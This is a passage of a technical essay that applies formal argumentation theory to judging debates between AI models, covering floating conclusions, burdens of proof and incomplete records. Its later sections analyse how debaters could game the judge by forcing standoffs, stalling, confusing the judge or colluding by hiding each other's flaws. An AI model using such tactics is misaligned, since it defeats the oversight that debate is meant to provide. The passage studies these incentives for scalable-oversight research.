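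With several extensions $E_1,\ldots,E_k$, the order of the steps matters. For a set $S$ of arguments, let $conc(S)$ contain every claim that some argument in $S$ supports. The adjudicator can compute either

$$conc(E_1\cap\cdots\cap E_k)\qquad\text{or}\qquad conc(E_1)\cap\cdots\cap conc(E_k).$$

| Order | Result of the first step | "There is an error" |
|---|---|---|
| intersect the extensions, then read off conclusions | $\{o_3\}\cap\{o_7\}=\emptyset$ | not accepted |
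| read off conclusions, then intersect them | two sets of claims that both contain it | accepted |

Intersecting the extensions before drawing conclusions never yields more conclusions than drawing them from each extension and keeping the shared ones, because an argument in every extension supports its conclusions in every extension. It yields fewer whenever there is a floating conclusion, which is one that every extension supports but with no supporting argument common to all of them.

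The rejection of $r$ is also floating, because both preferred labellings reject $r$ but no attacker of $r$ is accepted in both. To be consistent, an adjudicator who refuses floating conclusions should reject a root claim only if the same attacker of it is accepted in every preferred labelling.

How the adjudicator draws the graph can hide this. Let $n$ be "The proof needs a correction", and suppose that only $r$ attacks it. Since $r$ is out in both preferred labellings, $n$ is in under both and so belongs to the intersection of the extensions. Young calls this pattern *floating reinstatement*, and researchers have also tested it on people. A debater who can't get a floating conclusion accepted may therefore succeed by entering nearly the same claim as a separate argument.

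### Nixon and the yacht

The dispute about floating conclusions began in research on inheritance networks, which store generalisations such as "Quakers are normally pacifists" and let a program draw default conclusions from them. At a conference in 1987, Horty, Thomason and Touretzky presented a "directly skeptical" theory, which builds one set of acceptable arguments without first listing extensions. Ginsberg then raised a counterexample. Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers tend to be doves and Republicans tend to be hawks, and on Ginsberg's account both hawks and doves are politically extreme. A single consistent set can't contain both the argument that Nixon was a dove and the argument that he was a hawk, and choosing one would be arbitrary. Yet Ginsberg thought Nixon should certainly count as extreme.

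Makinson and Schlechta coined the term "floating conclusions" in *Floating conclusions and zombie paths* (1991). They held that one should accept a proposition exactly when every extension contains some argument for it, even if the arguments differ between extensions. They concluded that no theory based on a single set of acceptable arguments could be right. *Defeasible inheritance systems and reactive diagrams* (2008) cites a later proof that intersecting extensions differs fundamentally from the directly skeptical approach.

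Horty replies with an example about inheriting money. His parents, who have half a million dollars each, will both die within a month. He wants to buy a yacht, which requires a large deposit now and the balance in six weeks. He will lose the deposit unless he inherits at least one parent's money. His brother and sister, who are equally and extremely reliable, each write to him. His brother says that Father will leave his money to the brother and Mother will leave hers to Horty. His sister says that Mother will leave her money to the sister and Father will leave his to Horty. Both add that Horty is in good shape financially.

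There are two extensions, one for each sibling's letter, and Horty inherits half a million in both. He still would not pay the deposit. At least one sibling is wrong, so he finds it easy to imagine that both are, with Father's money going to the brother and Mother's to the sister.

Horty isolates the effect of the conflict by imagining that he receives the brother's letter first. With no contrary evidence, he may reasonably act on it. Then the sister's letter arrives. If it ought to reduce his confidence at all, a floating conclusion is less secure than one that a common argument supports. Horty claims only that a skeptical reasoner can therefore coherently refuse a floating conclusion while accepting one with a common argument.

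Horty answers two objections to the example. The first is that each letter should be split into two statements, which produces four extensions, including one where he inherits nothing, so the conclusion no longer floats. Horty calls this "wishful formalization" because it adjusts the input to get the desired output. The second is that people hesitate to rely on the conclusion because the stakes are high, since many would risk a deposit of one dollar. Horty replies that a logic would then have to sort conclusions by degree of support, with floating conclusions perhaps ranking below those supported by the same argument in every extension.

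He traces the usual acceptance of floating conclusions to an analogy with a valid inference. If $B$ or $C$ is true, and each implies $A$, then $A$ is true. The analogy works only if at least one extension is correct, and a skeptic need not assume that.

### Prakken's reply

In *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*, Prakken argues that the formal versions of Horty's cases omit information that the cases contain. In the yacht case, readers may assume that people normally tell the truth about their intentions. That assumption fails once the parents appear to have told different people different things. If the formal version includes both the assumption and the exception, some extensions leave Horty with nothing, and the conclusion no longer floats. Prakken concludes that the example shows only that further information can defeat the inference, as it can any default inference.

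*On Floating Conclusions* (Schuster, Broersen and Prakken, 2023) retells the example in a way that supports his warning about details. In this version, the brother has spoken only to the father and the sister only to the mother. If each parent is the best authority on their own money, the father's goes to the brother and the mother's to the sister. The evidence then suggests that no one else inherits anything.

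Prakken concedes more in cases about witnesses. If one witness says the suspect stabbed the victim and another says he shot the victim, Prakken agrees that the court should not yet conclude that the suspect killed the victim. But he would still accept floating conclusions in general, and would handle this case by adding a rule that witnesses who contradict each other lose their credibility.

For the two reviewers, the adjudicator can add this rule as an argument $u$, "The reviewers contradict each other, so neither is reliable", which attacks $o_3$ and $o_7$. Then $u$ is in, both objections are out, and $r$ is in. The adjudicator now accepts the proof, whereas under Horty's skepticism about the error it would only have withheld judgment. Prakken accepts a similar result in a case where one spy reports that the enemy is in the mountains and another reports that it is in the forest. If the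 reports discredit each other, the default assumption that the mountains are safe still holds. A commander might find that conclusion alarming, and an adjudicator should be wary of accepting the proof for the same reason.

At least the rule is now on record, so the opponent can attack it. After the reply $v$, "The reviewers worked independently, and one slip doesn't discredit both", $u$ is labelled out and the conflict between $o_3$ and $o_7$ returns, so every preferred labelling rejects $r$ again.

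Other floating conclusions seem fine to Prakken. Brygt Rykkje has a Norwegian name but was born in Holland. Norwegians and Dutch people both tend to like ice skating, so he probably does too. The conflict over his nationality doesn't cast doubt on either statistic. Similarly, if two readings of a legal norm both make someone liable, a judge has no reason to choose between them.

Horty and Prakken also disagree about what a counterexample can prove. Horty asks whether accepting floating conclusions is logically valid, so one clear failure counts against it. Prakken regards such patterns of inference as heuristics for justified acceptance, which can still be reasonable to use if they fail in individual cases.

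### Whether conflicting sources support what they share

Much of the disagreement is about whether two sources that contradict each other still jointly support what they agree on. A simple model shows how the answer can be yes or no. Suppose the ten-step proof is correct with probability one half and, if it is wrong, the first error is equally likely to be at any step. A careful reviewer always reports the truth, and a careless one names a step at random. Each reviewer is careful with probability 0.9.

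After one report that the first error is in step 3, the probability of an error is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.01}\approx 0.91.$$

The chance of this report is 0.1 if the proof is wrong and 0.01 if it is correct. A second reviewer now names step 7.

| Reports | Carelessness is independent | Both careful or both careless |
|---|---|---|
| step 3 only | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| step 3 and step 7 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

If the reviewers are careless independently of each other, the contradictory report makes an error in the proof more likely. At least one reviewer must be careless, but both must be if the proof is correct. In this model, the increase occurs at any reliability above zero. If the reviewers are always careful or careless together, the contradiction means that both were careless, and the probability of an error returns to its starting value.

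Horty's suspicion is right when a shared cause could have misled both sources, and Makinson and Schlechta's rule is right when the sources err independently. The attack graph is the same in both cases, so the graph alone can't distinguish them. An adjudicator who uses two copies of one language model as reviewers has particular reason to worry that the same flaw misled both.

Schuster and colleagues propose accepting floating conclusions by default, with exceptions. They compare ten examples and sort them by intuition, after asking people informally, most of them academics. They would accept the floating conclusion in four cases and reject it in six. Two kinds of exception cover the rejections:

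- A plausible compromise lies between the conflicting claims, and the conclusion doesn't follow from it.
- The conflict discredits the sources themselves.

Both exceptions describe ways the conflicting claims could both be false. If Anna says that a cup is red and Ben says that it is yellow, it may be orange. Both claims imply that the cup has a primary colour, which would then be false, and that its colour has a longer wavelength than blue, which would still be true. The same possibility explains why two cases from Horty differ. Someone who works in Vancouver and whose spouse lives in Toronto probably lives in one of the two cities, but someone who works in Alexandria, Virginia, and whose spouse lives in College Park, Maryland, may well live between them in Washington.

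An error in step 5 would be a compromise between the two reviewers' claims, but it would still be an error. The floating conclusion therefore stands unless the contradiction discredits both reviewers.

Institutions can also set a different standard. Suppose the police find a man with stolen jewellery, and he must have either stolen it or bought stolen goods. According to a personal communication cited by Schuster and colleagues, a German court can convict him of the offence with the lesser penalty, while a Dutch court needs evidence of which crime he committed.

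### Zombie arguments

Makinson and Schlechta's other objection to the directly skeptical theory concerns arguments that are not accepted but can still prevent the acceptance of others. They call these zombies. In Prakken's example, Dixon is a Quaker, a Republican and a resident of Chicago:

- $A^-$: Dixon is a pacifist, because he is a Quaker.
- $B$: Dixon is not a pacifist, because he is a Republican.
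- $A$: Dixon has no gun, because he is a pacifist (by $A^-$).
- $C$: Dixon has a gun, because he lives in Chicago.

$A^-$ and $B$ are equally strong and defeat each other, while $A$ is stronger than $C$ and defeats it. Horty's theory builds arguments step by step and discards one as soon as an argument at least as strong conflicts with it. It discards $A^-$ and so never builds $A$, which implies that Dixon has a gun. But Dixon may well be a pacifist, in which case the argument from living in Chicago fails. Under preferred semantics, one extension contains $A^-$ and $A$ and another contains $B$ and $C$, so the zombie $A$ keeps $C$ from being skeptically accepted.

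Prakken calls Horty's deep skepticism self-defeating, because refusing to take sides on pacifism leads to a confident conclusion about the gun. An adjudicator can avoid this mistake and still reject floating conclusions by using grounded semantics, or by accepting only the conclusions of arguments that belong to every preferred extension.

In the altered proof debate, $d$ is a zombie under grounded semantics, because it is undecided but still keeps $c$ from being accepted.

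### Blocking and propagating ambiguity

Defeasible logic, a family of logics for rules with exceptions, has names for the two treatments of zombies. A claim is *ambiguous* if there is a case for it and a case against it, and neither has priority. *Ambiguity propagation* spreads the doubt to whatever depends on the claim, while under *ambiguity blocking* later reasoning proceeds as if the claim had failed. In *Argumentation semantics for defeasible logic*, Governatori, Maher and colleagues give Dung-style semantics for one logic of each type.

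Grounded semantics propagates ambiguity. To see what blocking would do to an attack graph, one can extend the grounded procedure:

1. Run it until no further label follows.
2. Find a group of undecided arguments that can all reach one another through attacks and that no other undecided argument attacks.
3. Leave the group undecided, delete its attacks on arguments outside it, and continue from step 1.

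In the altered debate, the first undecided group is $\{d,e\}$. Deleting $d$'s attack on $c$ leaves $c$ unattacked, so $c$ is in and $r$ is out. With propagation, $c$ and $r$ stay undecided.

| Treatment | Label of $r$ in the altered debate | Label of $r$ with $o_3$ and $o_7$ |
|---|---|---|
| grounded (propagation) | undecided | undecided |
| every preferred labelling | in once, out once | out in both |
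| blocking | out | in |

Blocking benefits whichever side the ambiguous arguments were attacking. In the altered debate, $d$ was the proponent's only defence against $c$, so the opponent wins. With the two reviewers, the ambiguous arguments are the objections, so the proponent wins even though every preferred labelling rejects the proof. A debater could exploit this by answering a strong attack with an equally strong counterattack, since a standoff is enough to remove the original attack. Under propagation, the same tactic can at best leave the disputed claim undecided.

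*Relative Expressiveness of Defeasible Logics II* (2021) shows that blocking and propagating logics can simulate each other, so expressive power gives no reason to prefer either. Governatori and Rotolo argue in *Deontic Ambiguities in Legal Reasoning* that even within law, the ambiguity created by conflicting norms must sometimes spread to other norms and sometimes stay confined. Propagation fits the altered proof debate better, because if nobody knows whether step 4 is circular, nobody knows whether it answers the objection about division by zero. Blocking would uphold that objection anyway.

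## From an undecided claim to a winner

In the altered proof debate, $d$ and $e$ attack each other, and the grounded labelling leaves the root claim $r$ undecided. The adjudicator therefore needs another rule to turn this label into a result.

### Four ways to score an undecided claim

Let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. The proponent wins if $r$ is in, and the opponent wins if $r$ is out. Four mappings cover the remaining case, where $r$ is undecided.

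| An undecided $r$ counts | Proponent | Opponent | Result of the altered debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| against the proponent | 0 | 1 | opponent wins |
| against the opponent | 1 | 0 | proponent wins |
| as a draw | ½ | ½ | nobody wins |
| as no verdict | none | none | the adjudicator discards or repeats the debate |

The debater who loses when the claim stays undecided bears the *burden of persuasion*. Under preferred semantics, the proponent bears this burden if $r$ must be in under every labelling, and the opponent bears it if one labelling is enough. Even with the burden fixed, the choice of semantics can change the winner. When two reviewers name different steps as the first error in a proof, the grounded labelling leaves $r$ undecided, so the proponent wins if the opponent bears the burden, even though every preferred labelling rejects the proof.

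A draw determines the debaters' rewards but not what to do with the answer. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models debate as a zero-sum game and breaks ties by choosing randomly between the two answers. If someone intends to rely on the proof, it is safer to give each debater half the reward and treat the proof as unestablished. The paper also mentions letting the judge ignore suspicious or uninformative debates, which amounts to giving no verdict.

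### Forcing a standoff

A debater who can't refute a claim may still be able to make it undecided. Suppose the proponent is winning because $f$, "The proof of step 4 never uses step 5", attacks $e$. The opponent has no evidence against $f$ but repeats that step 4 relies on step 5, and the adjudicator draws an arrow from $e$ to $f$. Now $e$ and $f$ attack each other and $r$ is undecided. If the proponent bears the burden of proof, the opponent wins merely by contradicting $f$. If the opponent bears it, the proponent can defeat a sound objection the same way.

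To compare the mappings, suppose a debater would win 10% of its debates and lose the rest, but can turn 80% of those losses into standoffs. It then wins 10%, loses 18% and leaves 72% undecided.

| An undecided claim counts | This debater's average reward |
|---|---|
| against this debater | 0.10 |
| as no verdict | 0.36 |
| as a draw | 0.46 |
| against the other debater | 0.82 |

If an undecided debate gets no verdict, the share of wins among the debates that count is $0.10/0.28$. Repeating each undecided debate until it produces a winner gives the same share. Even in the simple debates that Kovařík and Carey analyse, debaters have incentives to confuse the judge or to stall to avoid losing.

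If one debater bears the burden of proof, that debater has no reason to seek a standoff, while the other has the strongest possible reason to seek one, because a standoff counts as a win for them. Legal systems face the same problem and often assign different burdens for different issues within one case.

### Producing evidence and persuading the judge

*Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (Calegari and Sartor, 2020) distinguishes two burdens. A party with the *burden of production* must offer evidence that would establish the claim if nobody argued against it. A party with the *burden of persuasion* must offer an argument that prevails over the counterarguments to the degree the standard of proof requires.

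The two burdens can fall on different parties. In a murder trial, the defendant must produce some evidence of self-defence before the court will consider it. The prosecution must then persuade the court that the killing was not in self-defence. If the evidence remains balanced, the court acquits.

An attack graph already assigns a burden of production, since a debater who doubts an unattacked argument must record an objection. But the graph doesn't show whether the opponent must prove that step 4 is circular or only raise a reasonable doubt about it. Gordon, Prakken and Walton argue in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (2007) that the mainstream formalisms of the time could express only the weaker requirement.

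### Carneades and its proof standards

Carneades, named after a Greek skeptic, evaluates statements as well as arguments. Each argument has premises of up to three types, which determine who must produce evidence:

- The debater who makes the argument must support an *ordinary premise*.
- An *assumption* holds until somebody questions it, after which the same debater must support it.
- An *exception* blocks the argument only if the other side supports it.

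The distinction matters when an opponent prolongs a debate endlessly by demanding justification for every claim. The opponent can question an assumption without giving evidence, and the proponent then has to answer, but an opponent who raises an exception has to provide evidence for it.

Carneades then gives every statement a proof standard. In the simplest version, an argument is *defensible* if all its premises hold, and Gordon and colleagues define three standards:

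| Standard | What the statement needs |
|---|---|
| scintilla of evidence | at least one defensible argument for it |
| best argument | a defensible argument for it with priority over every defensible argument against it |
| dialectical validity | a defensible argument for it and none against it |

The proponent has a derivation for the statement "Step 4 does not rely on step 5," the opponent has an argument against it, and neither has priority, so the statement meets only the scintilla standard. If the proponent must establish it by the best-argument standard, the proponent fails, $d$ no longer answers the objection about division, and the opponent wins. If circularity is instead an exception that the opponent must establish by the same standard, the opponent fails and the proponent wins.

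A statement in Carneades is either acceptable or not, so the model needs no separate rule for undecided claims. In exchange, its graphs cannot contain cycles. Two conflicting arguments can be represented as an argument for and an argument against one statement, but the model excludes longer loops in which exceptions depend on one another. Under a weak standard such as scintilla, a statement and its negation can also both be acceptable, since each needs only one defensible argument.

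In *On modelling burdens and standards of proof in structured argumentation*, Prakken and Sartor object that Carneades treats burdens and standards as independent, whereas the law first assigns a burden and then sets a standard for the party who bears it. In the murder trial, for example, Carneades initially represents self-defence as an exception to the argument for punishment. If the evidence on self-defence is balanced, the exception is not acceptable, and the argument for punishment succeeds. To get the right result, the user has to rewrite the argument partway through the case, making "It was not self-defence" an ordinary premise.

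### A higher standard leaves more undecided

Prakken and Sartor build the standard of proof into the comparison of strengths that decides which attacks succeed. When two arguments contradict each other, only the stronger one defeats the other if its advantage exceeds a margin $\beta$. Otherwise, each defeats the other. Prakken and Sartor use numbers from 0 to 1 as shorthand for a judge's comparisons, with $\beta=0$ for a preponderance of the evidence and $\beta=0.8$ for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

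Let the proponent of the altered debate have to establish $d$, and compare two pairs of weights:

| Weight of $d$ | Weight of $e$ | Preponderance of the evidence | Beyond reasonable doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | $d$ defeats $e$; $r$ is in | $d$ defeats $e$; $r$ is in |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | $d$ defeats $e$; $r$ is in | each defeats the other; $r$ is undecided |

Raising the standard turns a clear defeat into a standoff. The burden of persuasion, not the higher standard itself, then decides whether the proponent loses.

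Prakken and Sartor also distinguish default burdens from inverted ones. A party normally has a default burden for its main claim and whatever supports that claim. If the party fails to meet it, the claim is merely unproven. The law can place an inverted burden on part of the other side's reply. If the other side fails to meet that burden, the opposite of what it claimed holds.

In Italian law, for example, a patient who sues for malpractice must establish the claim for compensation, but the doctor must establish that there was no negligence. Suppose the arguments for and against negligence both have weight 0.5. Under the inverted burden, the court accepts that the doctor was negligent and awards compensation. If the patient instead had a default burden on negligence, neither side would have established its position on it, and the claim for compensation would stay undecided.

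### Applying the burden before the end

Calegari and Sartor build burdens into the labelling by first computing the grounded labelling and then revisiting the undecided arguments. They reject an undecided argument whose conclusion carries a burden if the argument doesn't prevail over its rivals or if one of the smaller arguments it rests on remains in doubt. The prosecution therefore fails if its case against self-defence depends on a witness who may be unreliable. An optional last step extends the new labels until they satisfy Caminada's two conditions.

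This can give the opposite result from breaking the tie at the end. In the altered proof debate, suppose the proponent bears the general burden for $r$, but the opponent bears the burden for $e$, the charge of circularity.

| Procedure | $r$ | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | $e$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grounded labelling | undecided | out | in | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| break the tie at $r$ | out | out | in | undecided | undecided | undecided |
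| apply the burden at $e$ first | in | out | in | out | in | out |

The opponent wins if the adjudicator waits until the end and breaks the tie at $r$. If the adjudicator starts with $e$ instead, the charge fails because it doesn't prevail over $d$. Then $d$ is in, the objection $c$ is out and $r$ is in, so the proponent wins. The general burden for $r$ never applies, because no doubt about $r$ remains. Starting with $e$ also produces labels that explain the verdict better, because breaking the tie at $r$ rejects the proof without accepting any objection to it.

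Placing the burden on $e$ has a drawback too, because the proponent can then win by answering a sound charge of circularity with an equally strong denial. An adjudicator should therefore place it there only if the opponent could realistically prove the charge, for example by quoting the line of step 4 that uses step 5.

The last step of the procedure may also fail. Calegari and Sartor give an example in which a claim leads through an intermediate conclusion to its own negation. If the claim carries a burden, no labelling completes the second stage, so the adjudicator needs a fallback.

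### Choosing among extensions

Kampik, Gabbay and Sartor (2021), in *The Burden of Persuasion in Abstract Argumentation*, apply burdens to the list of extensions instead of to one labelling. In the case with a single level of burden, the method is:

1. Delete the arguments that carry a burden and compute the extensions of what remains.
2. Compute the extensions of the full graph.
3. Drop an extension of the full graph if another agrees at least as well with every extension from step 1 and better with at least one.

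One extension "agrees better" than another with the result of step 1 if its overlap with that result contains all the same arguments and at least one more. If only $e$ carries a burden in the altered debate, the remaining arguments have one preferred extension, $\{r,b,d\}$. The full graph has two, $\{r,b,d\}$ and $\{b,c,e\}$. The second shares only $b$ with the result of step 1, so the method drops it and the proponent wins.

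If only $r$ carries a burden, the method doesn't produce a winner. Without $r$, the preferred extensions are $\{b,d\}$ and $\{b,c,e\}$, and each extension of the full graph agrees better with a different one of these. Both extensions of the full graph therefore survive, and the adjudicator still has to decide whether $r$ must be in both. A burden on the root claim settles a debate at the end, but for this method to produce a winner, the burden has to fall on one side of the conflict that caused the doubt.

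Kampik and colleagues developed the method partly in response to *The Burden of Persuasion in Structured Argumentation* (Calegari, Riveret and Sartor, 2021). One of their criticisms applies to the two reviewers, whose conflicting objections $o_3$ and $o_7$ both attack $r$, while $r$ attacks $n$, "The proof needs a correction." If $n$ carries a burden, then on their reading, the earlier model rejects $n$ just because $r$ is undecided. Their own method, with preferred semantics, accepts $n$ because both $\{o_3,n\}$ and $\{o_7,n\}$ survive. They argue that $n$ has met its burden, since its only attacker fails whichever objection wins.

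The earlier model also lets a self-attacking argument defeat a claim that carries a burden. An opponent could then defeat such a claim by declaring that no statement in the transcript can be trusted.

The newer method has no effect under grounded semantics or any other semantics that always gives exactly one extension, because there are no alternatives to choose between. It can also have no effect under preferred semantics. Suppose three expert witnesses undermine one another in a ring, and one of them also argues that a doctor was diligent, which attacks the patient's claim. The only preferred extension is empty. Kampik and colleagues therefore favour SCF2, a variant of CF2 that ignores self-attacking arguments and corrects CF2's odd results on long even cycles. SCF2 gives three extensions here, one for each witness, and two of them contain the patient's claim. If all three witnesses' arguments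 carry a burden, step 1 leaves only the patient's claim, so those two extensions survive and the patient wins. The method also allows graded burdens, and *A comprehensive account of the burden of persuasion in abstract argumentation* (Kampik, Gabbay and Sartor, 2023) again allows any number of levels.

### Claiming ignorance and defending the claim

None of these rules distinguishes a question that nobody can settle from one that a debater has deliberately confused. Irving and colleagues propose treating ignorance as an answer that a debater must defend. In the vacation debate, Alice could say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare with confidence. To refute her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that isn't offset by some incomparable advantage of Alaska.

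Their example is a 100-move debate about who wins a board game. Alice says that the game will take too long to resolve in 100 moves. The debaters then play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay her loss. If Bob wins within the limit, he has refuted her. Otherwise she has shown that the outcome depends on longer lines of play.

The existence of longer lines is not enough to justify ignorance. In another example, the debaters dispute whether a game tree has a value of at most 4, and they may make only two moves. One player, *max*, moves first and wants a high value, and the other, *min*, wants a low one. In the first tree, some paths are three moves long, but *min* can always reply by ending the game at 4 or 2. This proves the claim, so *max* can't justify ignorance. In the second tree, whose value is 5, *max* moves toward a long path, and *min* can avoid it only by ending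 the game at 10, which is too high. *Max* has shown that two moves are not enough to establish the claim.

In the altered proof debate, the proponent could say, "Nobody can settle in ten more statements whether step 4 relies on step 5." If the opponent then finds the line in step 4 that cites step 5, the claim of ignorance fails and the proponent loses. This makes a deliberate standoff riskier than under a rule that automatically awards a draw.

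Irving and colleagues warn that debaters might claim ignorance too often or too rarely. Debate is useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know anything for certain, but developers would notice this. They might not notice the opposite error, in which Alice gives a confident answer when she should admit ignorance, and Bob can't win by pointing this out.

### Penalising both debaters

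An adjudicator could try to prevent standoffs by making both debaters lose whenever a debate is inconclusive. Vojtěch Kovařík argues against this in a passage that Demski quotes in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. In his example, a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but would also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. Kovařík says he would point out the flaw if confusion led to a draw, but not if it made both sides lose.

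The numbers work if the 5% applies to debates in which the judge is not confused. Let $p$ be the chance of winning if the debater stays silent, and let a draw be worth half a win. Speaking up is then better when

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{draw:}\quad & 0.9(p+0.05)+0.05>p \iff p<0.95,\\
\text{both lose:}\quad & 0.9(p+0.05)>p \iff p<0.45.
\end{aligned}$$

At even odds, pointing out the flaw raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.545 under the draw rule, but lowers it to 0.495 if both debaters lose. The penalty gives debaters who are already ahead a reason to stay silent, even when they have found a real flaw.

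It also doesn't stop a losing debater from forcing a standoff. That debater gets nothing either way but can still deny the other side the win. Kovařík worries more broadly that if rewards are not fully adversarial, debaters have a combined reward to protect and may do so by not mentioning each other's flaws. Demski, whose scoring is not zero-sum, accepted that this worry applies to his game when the debaters are not already honest.

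## Verdicts on unfinished debates

An undecided label describes a conflict between arguments that are all on record, but an adjudicator may also be unsure what belongs on the record. Suppose three language models each draw the attack graph of the original proof debate. All three draw the objections $a$ and $c$ as attacks on the root claim $r$, but the first model omits $b$'s attack on $a$, the second omits $d$'s attack on $c$, and the third omits $e$'s attack on $d$. In *Acceptance in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks*, Baumeister, Järvisalo and colleagues suggest merging such graphs by treating whatever appears in all of them as certain and whatever appears in only some as uncertain.

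### Eight ways to complete the record

An *incomplete argumentation framework* is a tuple $(A,A^?,R,R^?)$. The arguments in $A$ certainly exist, and those in $A^?$ may or may not. An attack in $R$ exists whenever both its arguments exist, while an attack in $R^?$ may be absent even when they do. A *completion* fixes each uncertain argument and attack as present or absent, which gives an ordinary attack graph. An argument is *possibly accepted* if it is accepted in at least one completion and *necessarily accepted* if it is accepted in all of them.

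The merged proof debate has three uncertain attacks and therefore $2^3=8$ completions.

| $b$ attacks $a$ | $d$ attacks $c$ | $e$ attacks $d$ | Completions | Label of $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | either | either | 4 | out |
| yes | no | either | 2 | out |
| yes | yes | yes | 1 | out |
| yes | yes | no | 1 | in |

So $r$ is possibly but not necessarily accepted. The framework has no probabilities, so acceptance in one of the eight completions doesn't mean a probability of one in eight. If an adjudicator gives the three attacks independent probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the probability that $r$ is accepted is $0.9\times0.8\times0.3\approx0.22$.

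Every completion here is a debate tree, so skeptical and credulous acceptance coincide. If completions contain cycles, the adjudicator has to specify which completions and which labellings count. Suppose only the arrow from $d$ to $e$ is uncertain, and adding it turns the original debate into the altered one. Under preferred semantics, $r$ is possibly credulously accepted, because it is accepted in one labelling of one completion, but it is not possibly skeptically accepted, because in neither completion is it accepted in every labelling.

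Treating uncertain attacks as independent can also hide a verdict. *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks* allows dependencies between them, such as a rule that two attacks cannot both succeed. Suppose step 4 applies Lemma 2 at $n=1$. Then $b$ answers $a$ only if the proof never needs that case, and $d$ answers $c$ only if it does. That leaves six completions, and $r$ is out in all of them, so the opponent wins before anyone has checked any of the attacks. Mailly's *On Incompleteness in Abstract Argumentation* surveys two generalisations that are more expressive than the basic framework, and finds that the usual questions are no harder to compute for them.

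### When further questions cannot change the verdict

Odekerken, Borg and Bex, in *Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks*, call an argument *stable* if it has the same status in every completion. Once an argument is stable, the adjudicator can stop investigating its status. For example, after the adjudicator rules out $b$'s attack on $a$, four completions remain. Since $a$ is in and $r$ is out in all four, the adjudicator doesn't need to find out whether step 4 is circular.

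If the root claim isn't stable yet, the adjudicator can ask which uncertain items are still *relevant*, meaning that settling them could help make it stable. At the start, all three attacks are relevant. If the adjudicator finds that $d$ doesn't answer $c$, then $r$ is out, the proof has lost, and nothing else is relevant. If the adjudicator finds that $b$ answers $a$, the other two attacks still matter, because it takes all three findings together to establish that $r$ is in.

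The order of the questions affects the cost. With the probabilities above, an adjudicator who checks $b$'s attack first, then $d$'s and then $e$'s, and stops as soon as $r$ is stable, needs on average

$$1+0.9+0.9\cdot0.8=2.62$$

checks. Starting with $e$'s attack, which is the most likely to settle the matter, and then checking $d$'s and $b$'s, reduces the average to $1+0.3+0.3\cdot0.8=1.54$.

Odekerken, Borg and Bex describe an intake system for reports of online trade fraud that uses this idea. It stops asking questions when no further answer could change the outcome, and hundreds of people have used it every day since September 2019. *Stability in Abstract Argumentation* (2020), which introduced stability for attack graphs, proposed it for negotiation, where an agent should stop bargaining once nothing can improve its position. Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues extend stability and relevance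 to arguments built from premises and rules in *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information*. An adjudicator who has to justify a whole set of accepted arguments can use *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments* (2025), which examines what to investigate before the set's status is stable.

Computing stability can be expensive. Twenty uncertain items already give more than a million completions. The grounded labelling of one graph takes polynomial time, but Odekerken, Borg and Bex show that testing stability under grounded semantics is coNP-complete and testing relevance is NP-complete. On a debate tree with independent uncertain attacks, however, the adjudicator can test stability by working from the leaves to the root:

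- An argument can be in if, for each of its attackers, either the attack can be absent or the attacker can be out.
- An argument can be out if it has at least one attacker that can be in and whose attack can be present.

This works because the branches that start from an argument's different attackers share no arguments, so the outcome of one branch never restricts the outcome of another. The root claim is stable if it can receive only one of the two labels.

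Stability covers only the uncertain items that the adjudicator has listed. If a debater may still raise an unforeseen objection, a claim judged stable can still be defeated by the next statement.

### Lines cut off by a turn limit

A turn limit creates uncertainty of this kind at the end of each unfinished line. If the adjudicator treats the record as complete, the unanswered arguments at the limit are all in. Limiting the depth of the original proof debate gives these verdicts:

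| Replies allowed below $r$ | Arguments on record | Label of $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | $r$ | in |
| one level | $r,a,c$ | out |
| two levels | $r,a,b,c,d$ | in |
| three levels | all six | out |

The winner changes at every level, much as it does when debaters repeat a cycle of claims until the limit.

A better method is to record why each line ended. A line that ended in a resignation is complete. If a line ran out of turns, the adjudicator can add an uncertain argument that attacks its last claim. Suppose the opponent had no answer to $b$, but the proponent ran out of turns before answering $e$. The possible reply is $f$, "The proof of step 4 never uses step 5." Then $r$ is in if $f$ exists and out if it doesn't, so the adjudicator should allow another turn or apply the rule for undecided claims. Some interrupted debates already have a final verdict. If the proponent had instead given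 up on $e$ and the line about the lemma had run out of turns, $r$ would be out whatever the opponent added against $b$.

The advantage of speaking last doesn't depend on attack graphs. In a model by Kovařík and Carey, the world consists of many features, and a question asks for a number that depends on some of them. Each debater proposes an answer and then, in turn with the other, truthfully reveals one feature at a time. After $N$ turns each, the judge forms an estimate, and the debater whose answer is closer to it does better. One debater wants a high estimate and the other a low one. For any function $\varphi$ of their choices,

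$$\max_x\min_y\varphi(x,y)\;\le\;\min_y\max_x\varphi(x,y).$$

The debater who wants a high value chooses first on the left and second on the right. If $\varphi$ is 1 when the two choices match and 0 when they differ, whoever chooses second gets the value they want.

Kovařík and Carey prove that if both debaters play optimally and give answers $a_1$ and $a_2$, the one who argues second gains $|a_1-a_2|$. Randomising the order is fair to the debaters but doesn't make the answer right. They suggest using the difference as a warning, since a debate whose result depends heavily on the order probably tracks the truth poorly.

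### How many turns are enough

In this model, a debate in which each side gets $N$ turns leads to the true answer if the question depends on at most $N$ features, because either debater can reveal all of them alone and the other can't prevent it. If it depends on $N+1$ features, the error can reach 1, the largest possible, in the worst case, and one half on average.

Questions are particularly unfair to the honest debater when the answer requires many things to be true at once. Suppose the debate is about a correct ten-step proof, each debater has seven turns, and the judge gives each step a probability of $1/2$ until a debater shows that it is valid. The proponent verifies seven steps while the opponent talks about something else. Three steps remain unverified, so the judge ends with a probability of $(1/2)^3=1/8$ that the proof is correct, although neither debater has said anything false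 or found an error.

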